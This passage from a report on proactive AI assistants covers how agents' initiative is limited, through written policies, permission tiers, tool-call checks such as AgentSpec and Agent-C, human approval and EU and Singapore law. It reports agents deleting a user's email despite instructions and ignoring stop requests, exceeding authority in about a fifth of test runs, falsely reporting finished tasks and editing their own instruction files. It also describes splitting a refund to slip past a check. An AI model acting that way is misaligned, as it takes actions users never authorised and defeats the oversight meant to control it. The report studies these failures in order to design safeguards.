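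### Timing in real work

Field evidence is scarcer. For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a proactive assistant to Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days on their own work in May and June 2025. The assistant offered suggestions through a small notice that the developer could open, dismiss or ignore.

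Developers opened 52% of the offers that appeared after they committed code, that is, recorded a finished piece of work in the project's history. After they rejected an edit by the AI, they opened only 31% and dismissed 62%. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement". The pattern held over the five days, so familiarity doesn't seem to have made the badly timed offers more welcome.

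Participants who opened an offer did not necessarily accept the suggestion. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The usage data came from 18 machines, of which eight were still active on the fifth day, so the later figures may leave out people who disliked the assistant. JetBrains employed two of the researchers and recruited the participants from its own panel.

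Kuo and colleagues also report that developers responded to suggestions in 45 seconds when the assistant started the chat, compared with 101 seconds when they started it themselves. However, the chats developers started contained more example code, which takes longer to adapt than a ready-made change, so the comparison is weak evidence that unrequested help is easier to take in.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) tested timing more directly, in a laboratory study where 32 people answered knowledge questions in an online survey. The system used skin conductance and mouse movements to predict when each person was struggling, then offered an explanation from a language model. Accuracy rose from 41% to 62% when the offers followed the predicted need. Participants also rated this version more dependable than versions with random or deliberately misaligned timing.

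### Help that feels like criticism

Even well-timed help can be unwelcome if it suggests that the user isn't coping. Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, gave 92 people one of two stories about a programmer who is slow to write a new feature. In one story the programmer asks an AI assistant to take over, and in the other the assistant offers without being asked.

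People who read about the unrequested offer reported a greater loss of confidence in their own competence (4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.45) and less satisfaction with the assistant (3.14 compared with 4.23). The effect on confidence was stronger among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. In *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks*, a similar experiment with 135 people, offering help proactively made participants less willing to accept it.

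*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests an explanation based on research on colleagues. Unrequested help can threaten the recipient's independence and sense of competence, unlike requested help, which is part of the ordinary give and take between people.

But the stories used by Diebel and colleagues differ in more than who speaks first. The proactive assistant first remarks that the programmer is taking longer than usual, then says the programmer won't be able to review its code. In the other story, the programmer admits to being slow and chooses not to review the code. The unrequested offer therefore comes with criticism and a loss of control, though an assistant can be proactive without either.

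The published regression results also imply that lost confidence explains less than a fifth of the drop in satisfaction. Loss of control could well explain some of the rest. At the joinery, version D would probably cause less offence by saying that three invoices are ready to send than by saying that the owner is behind with the invoicing.

### Would a rule the user wrote do better?

None of these studies compares a rule that the user wrote with a trigger that a model chose.

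| Study | Who chose the moment | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The designers, using timers and error messages | A chat assistant that waits |
| Pu and colleagues | The designers chose six events, and the model could often stay silent | The same assistant, waiting for requests |
| Kuo and colleagues | The designers, though a model judged whether a request was unclear | Other moments, and chats that developers started |
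| Liu and colleagues | A prediction fitted to each person | Random and misaligned timing |
| Diebel and colleagues | The writers of the story | A story in which the user asks |
| Oh and colleagues, study of people | The writers of the stories | Help at a different depth, time or quality |

The closest thing to a comparison between fixed triggers and a model's judgment is in the field study. Developers opened 46% of the offers that appeared when a model judged their request unclear, compared with 52% of those that appeared after a commit and 31% of those that appeared after a rejected edit. The choice of event seems to have mattered more than whether a model was involved. But there were only 35 model-judged offers, and what they offered was different too.

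The results on timing are fairly encouraging for rules, because many of the moments that worked well are easy to specify in advance, such as a commit, a test run or the end of the working day. Some users also wanted to set the trigger themselves. One of the JetBrains developers wanted a review to start automatically after every commit, and several students in Chen and colleagues' study wanted to control when proactive help was on. Rules are less promising where the right moment depends on something like confusion, which produces no clear event. Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed rule such as "offer help after 30 seconds of inactivity" will misfire because people differ, but they didn't test one.

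Writing the trigger gives the user little protection unless the rule also limits how far the assistant may go. Participants lost trust in agents that ignored such a limit, even when the work was correct, and they would probably lose just as much trust if their own rule had started the work.

Predictability may be the strongest argument for rules, though no study varied it separately. Participants in Pu and colleagues' study were less aware of what the assistant was doing when it acted first without showing its position. In the story with one breach, trust stayed low even after the agent behaved well again. Both results suggest that people want to know what an assistant will do next. An owner who wrote the day-fourteen rule should be less surprised by a letter on day fourteen, and is unlikely to take it as criticism. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because people often mispredict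 what their own rules will do.

Even well-worded rules can still miss problems, because the joinery's owner can hardly write rules for problems nobody has thought of yet. Some of Chen and colleagues' students valued suggestions about things they "didn't know to ask for", such as spelling errors in their code.

A direct test would be fairly simple. One group of business owners could write their own rule for overdue invoices, while a second group let a model choose the day. Both groups would have the same model writing the letters and the same approval step. Researchers could then compare how many letters the owners sent and how many owners still had the assistant switched on after three months. A third group, using a fixed rule written by the software company, would help show whether owners care more about having a fixed rule or about having written it themselves.

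## How limits on initiative are written and enforced

Suppose the joinery's owner chooses to be an approver, level 4 on the scale of user roles, for version C of the invoice assistant. This level doesn't specify which actions are serious enough to need approval. To turn it into a limit the software can follow, the owner has to list the actions, decide what the assistant may do about each, and find a way to enforce those decisions.

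### A written policy for version C

The list should cover everything the assistant could do, even reading. The owner grades each action by how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it would be to undo, then puts the action in one of four classes: forbidden, ask first, act and report, or act freely. An action belongs in one of the first two if a mistake would be harmful and hard to undo. If a mistake is easy to reverse once somebody notices it, the assistant can usually act and report.

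The policy starts with its scope:

```
AUTHORISED BY   the owner
COVERS          customer invoices up to £2,000, at least 14 days overdue
STARTS          1 January 2027
ENDS            30 June 2027, or earlier if the owner withdraws it
NOT LISTED      forbidden
```

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the owner undo it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the bank records and this customer's invoices and emails | Low | There is nothing to undo | Act freely |
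| Save a draft, or send the owner a note | Low | Yes | Act freely |
| Mark an invoice as disputed, which stops reminders for 14 days | Low, but the money may come later | Yes, if the owner notices | Act and report the same day |
| Send the customer a letter | Moderate | No, only apologise | Ask first |
| Refund up to £200 | Moderate | Only if the customer agrees | Ask first |
| Refund more than £200 | High | Only if the customer agrees | Forbidden |
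| Agree instalments, pay a supplier or change bank details | High | Rarely | Forbidden |

The owner approves every refund, and the £200 limit caps the loss if the owner approves one without reading it.

The invoice for the table with the cracked top is for £900 and comes up on 16 March. The assistant finds the owner's promise of a new top, marks the invoice as disputed and drafts an apology. The owner sees the change in that day's report and approves the letter. While reading, the assistant also finds that the firm overcharged this customer by £340 by billing twice for an earlier job. The assistant isn't allowed to refund that much, but it can send the owner a note. The policy lets the assistant notice things that no rule mentions and restricts only what it does about them.

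A £1,600 invoice for a staircase comes up on 24 June. The customer has offered to pay half now and half in August. The assistant is not allowed to accept, so it tells the owner about the offer and asks to send a short acknowledgement. The owner is on holiday and approves the letter on 2 July, two days after the policy ended. The software blocks the letter, and the owner has to renew the policy or reply personally. This is inconvenient, but it stops an eight-day-old draft from going out when the customer may have paid or written again.

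### Who sets the ceiling, and what reopens it

A large company usually sets an upper limit for a whole system before anyone writes a list like this. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) describes a framework for setting that limit at the oil company ExxonMobil. The framework is based on the fact that an employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval.

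The framework has two scales, one for what a system can do and one for what the company allows.

| Level | What the system can do | What the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return a result | Carry out one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Recommend, while people do everything else |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and finish a task that a person defines | Act under supervision, if a person approves the action, can reverse it or has a way to limit the damage |
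| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, without approval for each action |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

Reviewers first assess the system's capability, which determines the highest level of permission available. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at level 1 needs a redesign.

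Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, each allowed to operate only at one level below its capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work at level 4, but the company holds it at level 3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of level 3 but may only advise, because the company can't easily reverse a mistake once equipment of the wrong size is down a well.

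The company can reconsider how much autonomy it permits without reassessing capability. For example, it could move the data system down to level 2 if operating conditions changed, and back up as the tools for undoing the system's repairs improved. A better model would raise the upper bound on autonomy, but somebody would still have to decide to raise the permitted level.

The two examples show how the company applies the framework but don't show whether it prevents accidents. The framework also has no clear place for version D of the invoice assistant, which only gives advice but does so unprompted. Level 2 covers advice only in response to a person's instructions or prompts.

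*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* assigns an agent a risk tier instead of a level of permission. The firm's own staff score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve points, such as how many systems it reaches, how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the high tier, as does level 5 on the scale of user roles. Low scores on the other eleven points therefore can't offset one dangerous ability. The framework also averages the scores, but under the published rules the average can't change the tier, because the highest score already determines it.

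The low tier calls for documentation, basic human oversight and logs. The medium tier adds controls such as limits on behaviour and an off-switch, and the high tier adds more, such as outside validation. Version C could easily end up in the high tier, because access to a third party's systems scores 3 and the joinery's account is with an outside bank. Outside validation seems excessive for an assistant that can only read the account. A firm with many small agents might find most of them in the high tier, and the tiers would then give it little help in deciding which agents to check first.

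*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that outside bodies issue autonomy certificates, which state the highest of the five user-role levels at which an agent may run. The issuer could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

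A certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and changing any of these could invalidate it. Renewal could be quick for small updates, but an agent whose developer adjusts the prompt every week would need many renewals. The certificate also wouldn't measure harm. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* itself points out that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

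| Limit | Who sets it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| The joinery's policy | The owner | The end date, or the owner's withdrawal |
| ExxonMobil's permission levels | The company's risk reviewers | Better ways to undo mistakes, more confidence, or worse operating conditions |
| TrustX tiers | The firm that built the agent | A change in the agent's abilities, tools or setting |
| Autonomy certificates | An outside body | A change in the model, prompts, tools or surroundings |

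All of these are decisions on paper, and something still has to stop the assistant when it tries to refund £340.

### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to enforce the policy is to paste it into the model's prompt. The model will probably follow it most of the time, but this failed in one well-publicised incident.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in her much larger real inbox the agent began deleting messages. It kept going after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini.

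The likely cause is that the instruction was lost when the software compressed a long history to fit the model's context window. When Yue asked afterwards, the agent replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This is weak evidence of what happened, because a model can produce a plausible confession without any record of the cause. Shapira and colleagues describe a safeguard in OpenClaw that prompts the model to save important information before compressing the history, but it depends on the model correctly identifying what is important.

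*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions in a simulated setting. The team, mainly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, collected 44 documented cases of this and built 286 tasks from them. Each task had a list of actions outside the user's instructions, none of which the agent needed to finish the job. The software didn't block these actions, so the results are evidence of how well instructions alone limit agents.

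Four models ran every task in three harnesses, with both low and high reasoning effort, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest (10.5%) for GPT-5.6 Sol with high effort in OpenAI's harness and highest (26.6%) for GLM 5.3 in the same harness. In one task, the user wanted the agent to find a quarterly target in its workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash went on to search outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

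Even among runs that completed the task, 19.1% included an unauthorised action. More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% with low effort and 19.1% with high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under an ordinary, harmless pressure (23.5% of runs) than when a malicious instruction was hidden in the material (17.6%). Perhaps developers have trained models more to recognise attacks than to recognise the limits of an assignment.

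The researchers chose situations known to cause trouble, so these figures don't mean that agents overstep in a fifth of everyday tasks. But they counted only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, so they may have missed others. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its verdicts on authority.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) tested agents in a less controlled setting. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break the team's OpenClaw agents. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and accepted false identities. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task that it hadn't. The agents also resisted some attacks, such as a request to help fake the sender of an email. The study was exploratory, so it gives examples of these behaviors but doesn't measure how often they occur.

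A more basic weakness of the set-up was that the agents could edit the files containing their own instructions. An owner who wrote the invoice policy in such a file would be relying on the assistant not to change it. Such an agent would also be hard to certify, since it could change its own prompt at any time.

### Fewer tools

A firmer limit is to give the agent no tools for forbidden actions, such as paying a supplier. With read-only access to Yue's inbox, her agent could still have suggested deletions but not made them.

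Withholding a tool works only if no broader tool can do the same thing. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted access to a command line. One agent trying to protect a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Removing a tool also blocks its permitted uses. The joinery's assistant needs the refund tool for a £150 refund but not for a £340 one. A developer can sometimes solve this by building a narrower tool, such as one that never refunds more than £200. Isolating an agent's tools in a sandbox also takes work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing its coding agent as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

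### A check on every call

The alternative is to keep the tool and check each request to use it. For example, when the model requests a refund, ordinary code compares the request with the policy, and the harness runs the tool only if the request passes. The code applies the policy even if the model fails to follow it or generates a justification for an exception.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for such checks. A rule names an event, one or more conditions and a response. Two lines of the joinery's policy would look roughly like this:

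```
rule @refund_limit
trigger   IssueRefund
check     amount_over_200
enforce   stop
end

rule @approve_letter
trigger   SendLetter
check     True
enforce   user_inspection
end
```

A developer has to write a short program to implement `amount_over_200`. A rule can stop the run, query the user, substitute a fixed action, or prompt the model to reconsider.

AgentSpec stopped over 90% of a coding agent's unsafe programs, by the researchers' count. Its rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers judged 58 of them harmless on inspection. In tests with a household robot, the rules prevented every dangerous action, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The checks took milliseconds.

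These conditions are favourable because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The joinery's owner has no such list, but a model can help write rules. Those written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87.26% of the risky programs it had not seen.

Some limits depend on what happened earlier in the run. In the cracked-table case, the main danger was that the model would draft a reminder without reading the customer's emails. A rule about the draft alone can't prevent this, but a rule about order can. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. In simplified form, the joinery's rule would be:

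```
before( draft_reminder(customer),
        search_correspondence(customer) )
```

Agent-C records every tool call, with its inputs and results. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C uses a logic solver to test whether the record could still satisfy the rules with that call added. If not, the model has to produce a different call. The rules can also refer to facts held by the tools, such as how a customer originally paid.

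In one of the tests, a shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the PayPal refund even though the policy was in its prompt. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person.

The table shows results for ordinary customer-service tasks. A task counts as complete only if the agent also followed the rules.

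| Model and setting | Limit | Followed the rules | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | Prompt only | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | Prompt only | 91.9% | 71.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | Prompt only | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | Prompt only | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
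| | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | Prompt only | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| | AgentSpec | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| | Agent-C | 100% | 35.8% |

The checks did not reduce task success here, partly because an agent that solved the customer's problem by breaking a rule got no credit. Their main drawback was that they slowed the agent down. With Qwen3-32B, an average task took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without it. Agent-C's developers also ran the comparison with AgentSpec, so an independent test might show a smaller gap between the two.

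Enforcing the rules in code, rather than only stating them in the prompt, made a much larger difference when customers were hostile. In 17 such shop cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules less than a quarter of the time with the prompt alone. It did what the customer wanted, against the policy, in 29.4% of cases with the prompt alone and in none with Agent-C.

Agent-C scores perfectly on following the rules because it blocks any call that would break them. The score covers only the rules that somebody wrote. Agent-C can guarantee that the model searched the customer's emails before drafting a reminder, but not that the model understood what it found.

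### Why the same kind of rule can start and stop an assistant

These checks are event-condition-action rules, like the one that starts version C on day fourteen. That rule monitors the invoices and the clock, while these monitor the assistant. The event is a proposed tool call, and the action is to block the call or ask a person.

Fixed rules are arguably better at stopping actions than at starting them. A starting rule can miss anything that its author didn't foresee or that no field records, such as the promise of a new table top. A stopping rule only has to recognise a limited set of tool calls, which arrive with details such as the amount and recipient already filled in. It can stop a £340 refund without predicting why the model would attempt one.

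However, nothing happens if the owner forgets a starting rule, while forgetting a stopping rule lets the action go ahead, so the joinery's policy forbids everything it doesn't list. As with a starting rule, the owner should try the policy on old invoices before relying on it.

### What a blocked assistant does next

An assistant might get around the refund limit by issuing two refunds of £170. Each passes the check, but together they total the forbidden £340. A rule that limits the total refunded to each customer would prevent this, but the owner has to think of it in advance.

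Microsoft has proposed dealing with the problem in the model as well. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A level 5 agent on the scale of user roles would instead look for another way to finish the task.

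Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. A model trained on it would still need the checks in code, because it might not detect that splitting a refund is a way around a rule. But good training would help with the gaps the owner didn't foresee. It would also cause some tasks to fail when a harmless workaround existed, and the owner would have to finish them.

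### Approval that people still read

Human approval is the last check before an action, and the only one that can catch a letter that is badly judged but breaks no rule. It depends on the person's attention, which fades. Anthropic's Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic acknowledges that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. Users can turn off all the prompts, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

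Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. As with clinicians' overrides of drug warnings, this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Most commands from a coding agent are probably fine, so a careful user would approve most of them too.

Anthropic's study of how people use its agents (also available as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026) suggests that supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. Anthropic interprets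 the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, though it notes that some users may have been changing a default setting they didn't like.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works better in programming, where people can often undo a bad change, than at the joinery, where nobody can stop an email once it has been sent. Yue, for example, was watching her agent and still couldn't stop it in time.

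A policy can help by requiring approval only for actions that matter. Suppose ten customers a month pay late and each run takes eight steps. Approving every step would mean 80 requests a month. Under the joinery's policy, the owner gets about ten requests, one for each letter, and can reasonably read them all.

Asking the user seems to help agents stay within their authority. In the study of 6,864 runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is only an association, though it remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Their simulated user also answered every question and never approved an action outside the instructions, which a tired user would do less reliably. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* warns that an agent with aims of its own could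 exploit a user's inattention to win approval for increasingly risky actions.

### Turning answers into standing rules

The assistant could also ask fewer questions by saving the owner's answers and applying them to later cases. If the owner rejects a reminder because a certain builder always pays after the summer holidays, the assistant could ask whether to skip reminders to that builder every August.

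Agents rarely ask users about preferences that will matter in later tasks. In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 20 simulated users a total of 284 hidden preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. Eight models first helped these users with everyday tasks and could ask them about anything. The users then went offline, and each model faced new tasks in which the right action depended on a hidden preference.

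By default, the models got 15.0% to 23.7% of these later tasks right. When the researchers supplied the relevant preference, they got 82.5% to 96.7% right, so the main difficulty was finding out what the users wanted. Encouraging the models to ask questions closed at most 15.5% of the gap between these scores. Requiring one question per session didn't help much more, because only 6% to 10% of the questions from the seven models that complied matched a hidden preference.

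The researchers made the test hard by choosing preferences that a helpful agent wouldn't guess and that the users never volunteered. An owner who rejects a draft gives the assistant a much better clue about what to ask. The approval screen is therefore a natural place for such questions, although nobody has tested whether agents would ask better ones there.

Stored answers can go out of date, and Wu and colleagues recommend that users be able to update and delete them. The assistant can immediately apply an answer that only narrows what it may do, such as "Don't chase this builder in August", because a mistake will delay one payment. If an answer widens what the assistant may do, such as "Refund anything under £50 without asking me", the owner should make the change in the policy itself, with an amount and an end date, so that the code that checks each refund can enforce it. An answer kept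 only in the assistant's memory is another instruction in the prompt, which that code does not enforce.

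## How law and official guidance draw the line

The joinery's owner can change the invoice policy, but governments also set limits on such assistants. The most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Singapore has published detailed guidance on agents, and the US standards agency NIST is developing its own. The joinery charges in pounds, but for the EU rules we assume it is based in Ireland.

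None of these sources defines rule-triggered assistance. According to Osmond and Jego, no major treaty, statute or regulation contains a widely adopted binding definition of agentic AI either, so existing laws deal with agents under broader terms.

### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act regulates "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines as systems that run on a machine, operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. They must also infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. Under Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the definition should not cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

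The Commission published a draft explanation of this definition on 6 February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission issues guidelines on AI system definition in EU AI Act* (2025). It formally adopted the text in July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

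The guidelines treat "varying levels of autonomy" as a low threshold rather than a scale. It excludes only systems that people operate manually throughout. A system that needs a person to type something first still meets the threshold if it produces an output that nobody "explicitly and exactly specified". The ability to adapt is optional.

The definition therefore depends mainly on inference. A system can infer, in this sense, if its developers built it with machine learning or with methods that reason from encoded knowledge. Early expert systems for medical diagnosis count, for example, because they drew conclusions about a patient from knowledge doctors had supplied.

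### Adding a model to the same rule

Versions A, B and C of the invoice assistant start on the same rule, but the definition separates them.

| | A: fixed reminder | B: drafted letter | C: agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have some autonomy? | Doubtful: it runs alone, but a person specified its output exactly | Yes: nobody specified the wording | Yes: nobody specified the steps or the wording |
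| Does it infer? | No | Yes, through the language model | Yes, through the language model |
| What does it produce? | A copy of a template | Content | Content and recommendations |
| Is it an AI system? | Almost certainly not | Yes | Yes |

The guidelines exclude "basic data processing", and one of their examples is a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month. Version A's search for unpaid invoices that are fourteen days overdue is nearly the same operation.

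In version B, the owner has changed only the source of the letter's wording, which now comes from a language model. Developers build language models with machine learning, and the guidelines give GPT technology, the basis of ChatGPT, as an example of a system that generates content. Version B is therefore an AI system even though the owner approves every letter, because the definition depends on how a system produces its output, not on who approves it. Version C is also an AI system, whether or not the owner has to approve its proposals. Under the guidelines, those proposals are recommendations if the owner approves them and decisions if no approval is needed.

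The border is less clear for more elaborate rules. Suppose the owner replaced version A's single rule with 200 rules that captured an experienced credit controller's knowledge, and a program chained them together to work out why a customer hadn't paid. People wrote every rule, yet the result looks like an expert system, which the Commission counts as AI. But the guidelines exclude a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions by a formula, even though it seems to infer at least as much as the credit control program does.

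Simple statistical methods are similarly hard to classify. A program that predicts each customer will pay after the average delay is outside the definition. The guidelines also list logistic regression, a standard way of estimating probabilities, among the well-established methods they exclude. But they include spam filters that learn from labelled emails, and a developer can build such a filter with logistic regression. Someone who uses the same method to predict late payers can't be certain which example applies.

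A rule written by a model, as in FARM, is also hard to classify. Once the user saves the rule, it runs without the model and behaves like version A. But it was not defined by people alone, and the guidelines say that inference may be present while a system is being built and absent when it is used. The argument for treating the model and the rule together as an AI system seems fairly strong, though a user who checked and rewrote the rule could reasonably call it their own.

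The European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the EU AI Act, so the classification makes little practical difference to most firms. The Act's main duties apply only to prohibited practices, high-risk systems and a few systems subject to transparency requirements.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

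- understand what the system can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act requires oversight to suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. It gives no scale for measuring autonomy, and it doesn't generally require a person to approve each output.

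A system is high-risk if it belongs to certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, with some exceptions. The list includes recruitment and judging whether a private individual is creditworthy. It doesn't include chasing invoices or paying suppliers, so version E probably isn't high-risk when it pays the timber merchant. It may become high-risk if it assesses which private customers can be trusted to pay in instalments. Version D could also be high-risk if it only advises the owner on that question, because the category depends on what the system is used for.

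These duties do not apply yet. For the listed uses, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) explains. The new date for AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, points out that the Act includes a stop requirement but doesn't specify who may stop a system, when they may do so, what a safe state is, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. If version E has offered a customer instalments and the owner presses stop before the customer replies, the software halts, but the offer still stands and the customer may accept it.

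Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from several countries and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Perez also had two language models independently classify reports of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents in the final set. Reported incidents are not a random sample, so the percentage is only a rough guide. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while in cases of economic or informational harm the gap was mostly legal or institutional. Summer Yue's deleted emails fit the pattern for agentic systems, since she had every right to stop her agent but couldn't do it from her phone.

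The Act divides duties between the provider who develops a system and the deployer who uses it. Osmond and Jego argue that it gives no clear way to assign responsibility when a firm changes what a system can do by putting somebody else's model in a loop and connecting it to a live database. Article 25 partly addresses this by giving the provider's duties to a firm that repurposes an existing system for a high-risk use. The joinery's owner could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system by telling a general-purpose agent to start judging customers' credit.

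### When a simple rule makes a legal decision

Article 22 of the GDPR uses a different test, which doesn't mention AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It protects individuals, including sole traders, but not companies.

Version A's reminder falls short of this test because it decides nothing of much consequence. But suppose the joinery sells fitted kitchens to private customers on credit and adds this rule:

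```
EVENT      a customer applies to pay for a kitchen by instalments
CONDITION  any of the customer's earlier invoices
           was more than 60 days late
ACTION     refuse the application
```

The rule has no model and infers nothing, so it isn't an AI system. But it refuses people credit automatically, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what Article 22 covers. European data protection authorities similarly count speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions in their 2018 guidelines. A rule of a few lines can therefore face a restriction that doesn't apply to version C, even though version C has an agent loop and access to bank records.

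Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a firm relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

An approval step can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if the approval is genuine. The 2018 guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to do more than make a token gesture. If an owner clicks "approve" on a batch of refusals without reading them, those decisions probably still count as solely automated.

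The Court of Justice extended the test in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to meet payment obligations and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused her a loan, one applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in outline, kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

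The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would be less protected, because the bank generally doesn't have the information needed to explain the score.

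The ruling matters for assistants that only make suggestions. If a software company sold joineries a tool that rated customers from 1 to 10, and the joineries refused nearly everyone below 4, the rating could be an automated decision by the software company. It is less clear that the ruling covers version D, which advises the owner within one firm. The owner can see the records the model uses, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller.

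A fixed rule does have a legal advantage because a firm can explain it. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The customer had been refused a phone contract worth €10 a month. The joinery could explain its kitchen rule in one sentence. It would be much harder to explain why a language model refused the same customer, and any explanation the model generated might not be accurate.

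The rules on automated decisions are also changing. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a firm could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. That proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's duties. In 2025, Britain passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which replaces its own version of Article 22 with more permissive rules.

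### Singapore's limits for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the most detailed of these official sources on agents. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Version 1.5 followed in May, with an update in June. The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

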